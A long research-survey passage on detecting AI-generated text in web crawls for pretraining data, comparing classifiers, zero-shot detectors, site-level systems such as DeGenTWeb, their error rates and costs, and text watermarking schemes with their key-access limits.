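A classifier learns which features to use during training, and its developers can only partly reconstruct them afterwards. Some of these features are single words. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A classifier that takes raw text as input can use these patterns, which the 14 measures of style in their study do not capture.

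Grammar matters too, but the relevant features vary by setting. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained a separate detector for each combination of seven generators, six ways of prompting and four kinds of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on the conditions they had trained on and much worse on others. The researchers then compared the drops in accuracy with shifts in 80 linguistic features. In some settings, accuracy closely followed the frequency of the passive voice or of short sentences. In others, tense or pronouns mattered more, and no single feature explained all the cases.

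A classifier learns whatever separates human from synthetic text in its training pairs, including the habits of particular models. When a company releases a model with different habits, some of those cues disappear. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector was passing some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released a retrained version. The company reported a threefold improvement on text from GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on text from Claude Opus 4.7. Retraining requires generating new mirrors with the new models, and until that is done, a filter lets some of the newest synthetic text through.

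Zero-shot tests need no retraining, but they too can become less accurate over time. Emi and Spero argue that probabilities from a weak scoring model become less informative as generators improve. Hans and colleagues found only a small decline between two older generators. Binoculars caught 92% of texts from GPT-3 and just under 90% from GPT-4. They suggest that Binoculars works across models because language models share nearly the same architecture and much of the same training data. If so, it should work less well on a generator whose later training has made it very different from the two models Binoculars uses for scoring.

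### Detection by rewriting

RAIDAR (Mao et al., 2024) relies on the observation that language models change human text more than synthetic text when asked to rewrite it. The detector gives a model a passage with an instruction such as "polish this" and computes an edit ratio between the passage and the reply. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the original, because the wording was already close to what a model would produce. The method resembles DetectGPT but uses the model's own revision instead of random changes. L2D also has a model rewrite the passage, but it learns from labelled examples how to measure the distance between the two versions, since some changes distinguish synthetic from human text better than others.

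Rewriting a page takes more computing time than scoring it. A model can score all the tokens of an existing page in a single pass, but it has to generate a rewrite one token at a time. Rewriting a 700-token page therefore takes roughly 700 successive steps instead of one. The extra time matters far more when filtering billions of pages than when checking a single essay.

### Structure instead of wording

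Detectors that depend on word choice have trouble with paraphrased text. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Madler's own detector relies on how a text is organised. It deals with company blogs, a kind of commercial site where synthetic text is common, so it is directly relevant to web pages.

Madler collected 2,250 blog posts that 268 companies had published before ChatGPT. A language model inferred a short brief from each post, and five newer models each wrote a post from that brief, producing 11,250 synthetic posts in total. Another model then answered a fixed list of questions about every post, including its audience, the order of its points, its evidence and how it brings in the company's product. After discarding unreliable questions and those whose answers depended on formatting, Madler used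 the resulting 176 structural features as input to an ordinary classifier.

On posts from companies outside the training data, a detector using only structure scored 97.0 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed synthetic texts and false alarms. When each model reworded its own posts, the score was still 96.1. Posts from all five models tended to share the same common arrangements, while human posts more often had rare ones.

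The method has two drawbacks as a corpus filter. First, it took 11 model calls per post, which would be about 24 billion calls for the November 2026 Common Crawl snapshot, and a word-level classifier that needs little compute was already almost perfect on text that nobody had reworded. Second, it might flag text by a person who only followed a chatbot's outline and pass a human article that a model had rephrased throughout, when the definition used here requires the opposite. Madler tested only posts that a model had written in one go, so how the method handles such cases is unknown.

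### Judging a whole collection

Estimating how much of a collection is synthetic does not require a verdict on each document. If a share α of the text is synthetic, the frequency of any word in the collection is a weighted average:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × synthetic frequency

Shan and colleagues found the word "additionally" 6.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. If a collection uses the word twice as often as human writers do, then 2 = (1 − α) + 6.1α, and α, the share of AI-edited text, is about 20%. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the same arithmetic, but with a detector's flags instead of a word. An estimate from one word is fragile, so when Weixin Liang and colleagues applied this approach to peer reviews at AI conferences in 2024, they combined many words and chose the value of α that made the observed text most probable.

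Counting words takes very little compute, but the estimate assumes that the two reference frequencies still hold. It will be too high if people have picked up chatbots' vocabulary, and too low if newer models use the telltale words less. A developer also can't use the estimate to decide which pages to remove.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score batches of documents instead. For each batch they compute the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly word sequences thin out from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the documents are. They expect synthetic text to have less variety, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The score is the distance between the batch and a reference sample from before the spread of generative AI:

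distance = √[ (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ]

Here f holds the batch's three statistics, μ holds their averages in the reference sample, and Σ records how much each one varies and how much they vary together. If the statistics were independent and lay 1, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the distance would be √6, or about 2.4. Dividing by Σ avoids counting the same evidence twice when two statistics overlap. To set the cutoff, Myakala and colleagues score many samples of other old text and pick a value that few of them exceed. A developer can then remove the highest-scoring batches until the rest of the corpus falls below the cutoff.

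In their trials, the score ranked corpora by the amount of synthetic text, even when that text came from a held-out family of generators. The experiments were small, in English, and mostly used small generators. They also showed that a developer who prunes more than the true synthetic share starts to lose good text.

SynthSentry's first statistic is based on the expectation that generated text has a less varied vocabulary than human text, but Shan and colleagues found that generated text has a more varied one. The score measures distance from a reference sample in either direction, so it would rise in both cases, but it would rise just as readily for unusual human text. Myakala and colleagues therefore calibrate separately for fields such as law and medicine. A web crawl mixes so many kinds of writing that finding a suitable reference sample for each batch could be difficult.

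### Must detection eventually fail?

Language models learn by imitating human text, and a perfect imitation would leave nothing to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a mathematical limit. The argument uses the total variation distance between two sources of text, which is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap. The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so for any detector whatsoever:

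sensitivity − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

If the distance is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of synthetic ones, whatever its design. As the distance shrinks towards zero, the performance of every detector approaches that of random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that enough samples make the two sources distinguishable unless they are identical. Suppose some feature appears in 55% of synthetic texts and 45% of human ones. That gap is almost useless for judging a single text. But among 500 independent texts from one source, the feature would appear in about 275 if they were synthetic and about 225 if they were human, with a standard deviation of about 11. A cutoff at 250 would misidentify the source a little more than 1% of the time.

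Both results are correct, but detection in a web crawl depends on whether the extra samples exist. A site with hundreds of pages supplies them if the same generator wrote all the pages, but a short page on an otherwise human site does not. Longer pages help, and Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars becomes more sensitive with more tokens. However, the sentences of one article depend on one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. Pooling pages from unknown and mixed sources can reveal the overall synthetic share, but not which pages to drop.

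The limit also depends on how much model text differs from human text, which the theory does not specify. Pretraining makes a model's text more like human text, but later training gives chatbots a recognisable style. Current detectors work well on unedited model text, which shows that the difference there is still large. It is much smaller for human text that a model has lightly edited. When training EditLens, Thai and colleagues label text with edits below a minimum size as human, because a corrected typo or a single added comma leaves no trace that a detector could find.

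## How accurate are detectors on web pages, and what would filtering a crawl cost?

Most published accuracy figures for detectors come from tests on clean essays, articles and reviews. A developer filtering a crawl must also run the detector on pages with menus, product lists, comment threads and text in two languages, where it makes more mistakes. Small differences in error rates matter because an average crawl contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to judge.

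### From test sets to crawled pages

Visokay and colleagues compared five detectors before choosing two for their survey. They tested Open Pangram and a smaller classifier from the same company, two versions of Binoculars, and the commercial Pangram 4. Open Pangram's false-positive rate rose from 1% on a standard test set to 4.5% on English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% on bilingual ones. Binoculars, with its cutoff set in the same way, flagged 3.0% and 2.8% of those pages.

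The rates also vary among English pages, and the two detectors have trouble with different ones.

| English pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

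Open Pangram makes the most false alarms on long pages, which contain most of the words in a crawl, so a filter would probably remove more than 4.5% of human text by word count. It also does badly on the most heavily linked sites, where synthetic text is rarest. The page templates that seem to trigger it can appear on many pages of a large platform.

Sensitivity is also lower than the headline figures suggest. Open Pangram caught 89.9% of fully generated texts across all the labelled English collections, but one collection came from the same dataset as its training material. Without that collection, the rate falls to 72.5%, the figure used in the earlier calculations. On RAID, a public benchmark of text mostly from models from around 2023, Open Pangram caught 72.0% and Binoculars 72.7%.

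Open Pangram and Binoculars differ much more on mixed writing. In a set of essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars may therefore suit a developer who wants to keep human drafts that a model has polished, and Open Pangram may suit one who wants to remove them.

In languages other than English, Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of synthetic texts and Binoculars 15.1%, while Pangram 4 detected 70.8% of the same texts. These rates may not apply to the web as a whole, because more than half of the non-English pages in the survey were in languages that the labelled collections did not cover.

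### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors do much better, though the companies that sell them produce many of the figures. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports Pangram's own results for Pangram 4. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the human texts in that test were a million English samples from FineWeb, whose web pages had already been through a quality filter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors in the versions available in June 2026, using 495 human passages from before 2022 and passages that three recent models had written from a basic prompt.

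| Who ran the test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Synthetic texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, according to The Decoder | Pangram 4 | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | about 13% in English, 29% in other languages |
| He and Govindan | Pangram | 0 of 660 | 0 of 660 |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
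| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

The false-positive figures for Pangram agree well. A true rate of about 0.6% could produce a result of 0 in 495, so the 20,100 old web pages are stronger evidence. At the company's own rate, we would expect about one false positive among those pages, and Visokay and colleagues found two. Pangram supplied free credits for that test but had no say in the research.

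The figures for missed text are less consistent. The 13% is derived from the detector overlaps that Visokay and colleagues report for 2,891 synthetic texts from RAID. The company's model card for Pangram 3.3, by Masrour and colleagues, reports a miss rate of 0.93% on a larger random sample from the same benchmark. The samples differ, but it is not clear why an older version did so much better. Miss rates also vary with the type of text. Epoch AI found that the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author, and 24% to 29% of scientific passages. Rewording synthetic text also lowers detection, so sensitivity on unaltered text is best treated as an upper limit.

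Nobody knows for certain which ordinary crawled pages are synthetic, but detectors can be compared with each other. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3, and the two gave the same verdict on 96% of them. High agreement is expected, because most pages are human-written and the detectors rarely flag anything. Pew's kappa statistic, which corrects for this, was 0.61, which implies that the detectors would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance. They give similar totals but often disagree about which pages to remove.

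### Judging whole sites: DeGenTWeb

DeGenTWeb, a system by He and Govindan, classifies whole websites instead of single pages. It looks for sites whose informative prose comes mostly from a language model. It relies on the Binoculars detector, which is often wrong about a single page, but if the same source wrote most of a site, correct results should outnumber errors given enough pages.

DeGenTWeb extracts the main text of each page and drops pages that are likely to mislead the detector. A page must have at least 200 tokens of English and pass a relaxed version of the quality rules used for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. These rules reject repetitive text, long lists and pages with too few common English words. The system also drops a page if more than half of its content appears elsewhere on the same site. In the Common Crawl sample, 20.7% of pages passed all these filters.

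The system then runs Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages from each site and calculates the nine deciles of their scores (the values below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the scores fall). A linear support vector machine labels the site by multiplying each decile by a weight and comparing the total with a cutoff. The deciles preserve information that an average would lose. A site with a few machine-like pages among many human ones has low values only in its bottom deciles, whereas a generated site has low values in nearly all of them.

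He and Govindan needed sites of known origin to train and test the classifier. Their human examples were 10,000 sites that Common Crawl archived in 2014. To make generated examples, they took 1,172 such sites and had language models write a short description of each page, then a new page body from the description alone. The original menus, sidebars and footers stayed in place. They also built 84 sites with two commercial AI website builders, Wix and B12, and kept these for testing.

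DeGenTWeb reports 90th-percentile error rates from 30 trials, each trained and tested on different random halves of the data. The detector wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human sites and missed 1.5% of the generated ones. It missed 2.2% of the Wix sites and 2.6% of the B12 sites. In each trial, it flagged one to three of the 328 sites whose human text a model had only polished. The table shows how much the page filters and using several pages contributed.

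| Set-up | Human sites wrongly flagged | Generated sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pages, any English text | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| and at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
| and quality rules | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| and no repeated content | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| All filters, but only one page per site | 0.70% | 15.2% |

Most of the improvement from filtering came from the length requirement and the quality rules, which pretraining pipelines already apply in some form. This suggests that a detector will make fewer mistakes if a developer runs it after quality filtering. It may also partly explain the company's low error rate on FineWeb pages.

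DeGenTWeb classed 7.3% of 117,069 Common Crawl sites as dominated by generated text. Among the newest sites, the share was 20.9% in early 2026, down from 25.0% a year before, but the lower figure is based on only 2,839 sites. He and Govindan suspect that the system was missing text from newer models, and their later tests support this. After Wix overhauled its website builder in September 2026, the researchers generated 67 new sites with it, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them. The pages on these sites had a median Binoculars score of 0.97, well inside the human range, compared with 0.86 for the older Wix sites.

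He and Govindan then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. Their system, which used the Binoculars detector, missed every site from Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). It missed six of the seven from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between zero and two of the seven from each of MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. When they replaced Binoculars with Pangram's commercial detector, the system caught all 67 new Wix sites. In a page-level test on 660 of the new Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014, Pangram labelled every page correctly, whereas any single cutoff on the Binoculars score would have misclassified at least 37.5% of the pages. Checking more pages per site can't fix Binoculars' misses, because it averages out random errors but not a detector's failure to recognise a particular model.

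### What a filter would remove and leave behind

Suppose a developer runs Open Pangram on 1,000 English pages from August 2026, when 32.8% of such pages were synthetic. With a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, it flags 238 of the 328 synthetic pages and 30 of the 672 human ones. Precision, the share of flagged pages that are synthetic, is 238/268, or 89%. Deleting every flagged page leaves 90 synthetic pages and 642 human ones. This lowers the synthetic share from 32.8% to 12.3% and removes 4.5% of the human pages.

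The share of synthetic pages left after filtering depends mainly on sensitivity, which is the less certain of the two rates. Open Pangram's lowest sensitivity on any English collection outside its training data was 66%. At that rate, 14.8% of the remaining pages would be synthetic, compared with 4.9% if it caught 90% of synthetic pages.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 6% of pages are synthetic, close to the estimates for .edu and .gov sites, the same detector flags 44 of 60 synthetic pages and 42 of 940 human ones. Only 51% of the flagged pages are synthetic, so the developer deletes almost one human page for every synthetic one. Filtering still reduces the synthetic share to 1.8%, but there was much less synthetic text to remove. Open Pangram's lower false-positive rate on .edu pages, 2.2%, would raise precision there to 68%.

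Filtering works worse on bilingual pages, which make up a quarter of the eligible pages in a crawl. About 20% of them are synthetic, and Open Pangram's false-positive rate on them is 28.5%. If its sensitivity is the same as on English pages, it flags 147 synthetic pages and 227 human ones in every 1,000 bilingual pages, so most of what the developer deletes is human writing.

A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more synthetic text. For Binoculars on RAID, He and Govindan cite results in which lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the miss rate from 20% to 27%. Another option is to delete a page only if two detectors flag it. This works well if their false alarms are independent, since both will then rarely be wrong about the same human page. Visokay and colleagues tested this on 1,769,938 old pages containing English. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged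 5,278 of them, or 0.3%, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. On RAID, both flagged 1,670 of 2,891 synthetic texts, or 57.8%.

The table applies these rates to the same two examples. Its last row uses the sensitivity of about 87% and the false-positive rate of 0.01% that Visokay and colleagues reported for Pangram 4.

| Rule for deleting a page | Precision at 32.8% prevalence | Synthetic share left | Precision at 6% prevalence | Synthetic share left |
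|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram flags it | 89% | 12.3% | 51% | 1.8% |
| Open Pangram and Binoculars both flag it | 99% | 17.1% | 93% | 2.6% |
| Pangram 4 flags it | over 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.8% | 0.8% |

On benchmark figures, the agreement rule keeps nearly all the human pages and leaves only a little more synthetic text. On recent crawls, however, Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags. Of the 268 flagged pages in the first example, the developer would delete between 21 and 35, and about 31% of the remaining pages would still be synthetic. The most likely reason is that Binoculars no longer recognises text from many current models, as He and Govindan found. The rule keeps any page that Binoculars misses, even if Open Pangram flags it.

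Two detectors that both keep up with new models would do better. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares an earlier version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero flagged 392 of the 500 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 10 of the 500 that Pangram labelled human. A filter that required both to agree would have kept 108 of the articles that Pangram flagged, though nobody knows how many of those were written by people.

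### What it would cost

In the survey by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram processed 30.1 texts per second and Binoculars processed 10.6. At those speeds, scoring the 1.59 billion eligible pages in an average crawl would take a single process 611 days with Open Pangram and almost five years with Binoculars. The work is easy to divide among machines, so a developer could finish within a month by running 21 processes for Open Pangram or 58 for Binoculars.

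The price depends mostly on whether the detector is open or commercial. He and Govindan spent about $300 on rented computing to classify 100,000 sites with Binoculars, which is open, and estimate that Pangram, which is commercial, would have cost over $100,000. At 15 pages per site, that is about $0.0002 a page for Binoculars and at least $0.067 for Pangram. The table applies these prices to larger collections. The last row uses the number of web documents that went into the Olmo 3 corpus after deduplication and quality filtering.

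| Collection | Pages | Binoculars | Pangram's commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGenTWeb, 100,000 sites | 1.5 million | $300 | over $100,000 |
| One average crawl, eligible pages | 1.59 billion | about $320,000 | over $100 million |
| Web documents in Olmo 3 | 3.15 billion | about $630,000 | over $200 million |

These are rough figures. A large buyer would negotiate a discount, and Open Pangram should cost about a third as much as Binoculars on the same hardware because it is nearly three times as fast. Even so, developers of any size could afford an open detector, while most could not afford a commercial one at a price near the list price.

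The open detector also needs little computation compared with training. For a model of a given size, processing a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it. A detector with 3 billion parameters would therefore add about 3% to the computation needed to train a model with 30 billion, if it scored only the training text. Scoring all 252.6 billion documents at the start of Olmo 3's pipeline would have taken 80 times as much computation as scoring the ones that reached the corpus, which is another reason to put detection at the end of the pipeline.

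#### Cheap classifiers as a first pass

A developer could also run a small classifier on every page and send only the suspicious ones to an expensive detector. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, since the second detector will correct most of them, but any synthetic page the classifier misses stays in the corpus. Suppose it forwards 40% of pages, including 95% of the synthetic ones. The expensive detector then costs 60% less to run than it would on every page, and if it catches 87% of the synthetic pages it receives, the two together catch about 83% of all synthetic pages.

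Small classifiers can be very accurate on text that resembles their training data. On company blog posts, Madler obtained a perfect score with a small fine-tuned language model and 99.3 out of 100 with a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. But both had been trained on company blog posts from the same five generators used in the test.

Other results are much worse. Visokay and colleagues dropped the smaller of Pangram's two open classifiers because it never beat the larger one on unfamiliar text and caught only 0.5% of synthetic texts in other languages. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero.

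One way round this would be to train the small classifier on web pages that a commercial detector has labelled. Hugging Face built its FineWeb-Edu filter in much the same way, by training a classifier on a large model's grades. At the price He and Govindan paid, labels for 500,000 pages would cost about $38,000. The small classifier would learn the commercial detector's mistakes and make others of its own, and it would need new labels whenever important new models appeared.

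#### Deciding by site

Judging sites is even cheaper when the sites are large. He and Govindan found 18 generated sites that shared one advertising account and together had more than 290,000 posts. A developer could judge all 18 by scoring 15 pages from each, or 270 pages in total, which would cost about $20 even with the commercial detector.

Many sites are too small to judge as a whole. Of the about 1.3 million Common Crawl sites that He and Govindan began with, only 9% had 15 pages that passed their filters. Most of the growth in synthetic text has also occurred on small sites, so a developer would still need page-level decisions for much of it.

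Among 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14.0% also had clearly more machine-like scores afterwards. When He and Govindan shuffled the page dates at random, only about 1% showed such a change. Deleting these sites entirely would remove years of human writing, so a site-level classification should apply only from the date of the change.

### Whose writing would a filter remove by mistake?

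Losing 4.5% of human pages will change what a model learns, because the synthetic-text filter keeps removing the same kinds of writing. If the losses were random, they would hardly matter to a developer whose quality filter already discards nine pages in ten.

Detectors that measure predictability can mistake famous texts, such as the US Constitution, for synthetic text. In He and Govindan's tests, DeGenTWeb flagged a whole site, htmlbible.com, because it hosts the Bible. A developer can exempt well-known works by listing them, but less famous texts that many sites have copied may be harder to list in advance.

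Even commercial detectors misclassify some formulaic and unusual writing. Masrour and colleagues report that in Pangram's own tests, Pangram 3.3 had a false-positive rate of 0.49% for poetry, compared with 0.04% for how-to articles and 0.02% for recipes. Sixteen of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged in Epoch AI's test were fiction. Repeated site text can also mislead a detector. DeGenTWeb flagged an HP shopping site because footer disclaimers remained in the extracted text.

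The best-known concern is that detectors wrongly flag text by people who write in English as a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The likely cause is that writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and perplexity-based detectors tend to flag predictable text.

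Later results are much better, at least for one product. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram's detector was not biased against non-native writers, and Pangram's model card for version 3.3 lists no false alarms on the same 91 essays. With so few essays, the true rate could still be about 3%, and Pangram warns in the card that companies can easily train on a public benchmark. The card also lists fewer false positives on non-native writing as an improvement over version 3.2, so that version must have produced some. These tests all come from the company and concern its commercial detector, so they are of little help to a developer who can only afford an open one.

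Translated text is a related problem. Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.17% of human academic writing translated with Google Translate, compared with 0.02% of academic writing in English, and Pangram acknowledged a slight increase in such errors with that version. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's intended scope. If a small business writes its page in Portuguese and has a language model translate it into English, the page presents a person's information entirely in the model's words. A developer has to decide whether to keep such pages before it can judge whether flagging them is a mistake.

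## Could watermarks let a crawler recognise synthetic text?

A watermark is a deliberate signal that a person writing without the secret key should match only by chance. Other detectors rely on writing habits that some people share and that newer models may lose. A corpus builder with the right keys could test for watermarks with little computation and a predictable error rate, but companies must first mark their text and then let other people check for the mark.

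### Green lists

Much later work builds on the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023). Before the model picks a token, a program combines the previous token with a key to produce a number, called a hash. This number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so the split changes with the previous token. The program then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ, and the model samples as usual.

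Suppose the model is continuing "The weather today was cold and", with a 60% chance of "overcast" and a 40% chance of "grey", and only "grey" is green. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 83%. The effect is much smaller when only one word fits. A red word that starts at 99.9% keeps a probability of at least 99.3%. The watermark therefore builds up where the model has a real choice between words, meaning where entropy is high.

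Detection requires the key but not the model or the prompt. A program recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, then T tokens of unmarked text should contain about γT green ones, and the test statistic is

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. The table shows a short and a long text, each with 70% green tokens, when half the vocabulary is green.

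| Length | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | Chance of such a z in unmarked text (normal curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 25 | 35 | 2.8 | about 1 in 430 |
| 500 tokens | 250 | 350 | 8.9 | about 1 in 5 billion billion |

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small open model had written as continuations of news-like text. They used a cutoff of z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000, and caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, typically ones in which the model had reproduced memorised human writing.

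Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography of him will contain that pair dozens of times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each distinct pair only once.

### Keyed randomness

A green list changes the model's probabilities. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method that changes only the source of the random numbers used for sampling. The key and the preceding tokens generate a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the model outputs the token with the highest value of

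r^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", the values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Other preceding words would give other numbers, and over many contexts "overcast" would still win 60% of the time. As *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains, the method leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over the hash values. To find the mark, a detector adds up −log(1 − r) for the tokens on the page. This quantity averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the method favours tokens with a high r.

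SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by tournament. Suppose the model draws four candidates from its probabilities and gets "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "wet". For each round, the key and the preceding tokens give every word a value of 0 or 1, and the word with the higher value wins its match. If "overcast" and "wet" have a 1 in the first round and "grey" has a 0, "overcast" beats "grey", and a coin toss decides the match between "wet" and the other "overcast". If "wet" wins the toss and has the higher value in the final, the model writes "wet". More rounds make the watermark stronger. The simplest detector recalculates these values for the words on a page and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

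According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger mark and another that preserves quality. Google DeepMind tested the second mode in a live evaluation covering about 20 million Gemini responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. The test measured quality, not how often a detector would find the mark on a web page.

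Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of unmarked text, they detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code, detection was barely better than chance. They scored each text by a simple average, and the trained detector that Google also released may do better.

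Results also depend on the text's length and the model that wrote it. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar averaging detector on 1,000-token passages and caught 97.8% of them at the same nominal error rate.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

Three large providers now watermark text, mainly because EU law requires them to make generated content detectable.

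| Provider | Watermark | Text that carries it | Who can test a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini output, since 2024 | Google; no public checker for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, under a policy that began in August 2026 | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU, since October 2026, and API output anywhere if the customer opts in | Researchers first |

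Google DeepMind's team described the Gemini rollout as the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Google released the method but not the key it uses for Gemini. Google's public checker handles images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to the editing service Vappingo.

Anthropic has the widest stated coverage. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including those available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Text from six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the sampling settings.

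OpenAI's textGrain combines green lists with Aaronson's kind of sampling (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026) and limits how much of the model's randomness the mark may use up. The coverage in the table comes from Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026). OpenAI says it detects about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1% (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026).

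None of the three is known to share text detection with crawlers or rival developers. Anthropic's preview is open to regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access starts with researchers. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark. Each provider can look for its own model's text in a crawl, but nobody outside these companies can look for text from all three.

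Providers have reason to be careful with their keys because in these schemes the same key creates and detects the mark, so a rival that held it could produce text that appears to come from Claude or Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues describe an alternative in which a public key lets anyone verify a mark but not forge one. Providers could also run the detector themselves and let crawlers submit pages, but a corpus builder would then have to send billions of pages to each competitor.

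### Testing a billion pages

Dao and colleagues note that most text watermarks, including SynthID-Text and textGrain, can be detected with only the key and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If the keys were available, checking for these watermarks would therefore take far less computation than running a language model over every page, as Open Pangram and Binoculars do.

False alarms are a bigger concern because the crawler does not know which model might have written a page and must test it against every key. The three deployments above would need only three keys if each company used one. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking, though some may rely on another company's model. A provider could also change its keys from time to time or give each customer a different one. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check how many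 keys a company uses.

If each test wrongly flags a share a of unmarked pages, and the tests are independent, then with k keys the share of unmarked pages with at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − a)^k

The table applies this to the 1.59 billion eligible pages in an average crawl. The last two columns give the cutoff needed for each key.

| Keys tested | Unmarked pages flagged at 1% per key | z needed to flag 0.1% in total | z needed for one false flag per crawl |
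|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 3% | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| 190 | 85% | 4.4 | 6.9 |

A filter can tolerate far more than one false positive per crawl. At a total false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly remove up to 1.6 million pages, whereas Open Pangram wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written English pages. But the 1% false-positive rate common in research is too high even when testing for only one key. At that rate, if 20 of every 1,000 pages carry a provider's mark and the test catches 57% of them, it will flag about 11 marked pages and 10 unmarked ones.

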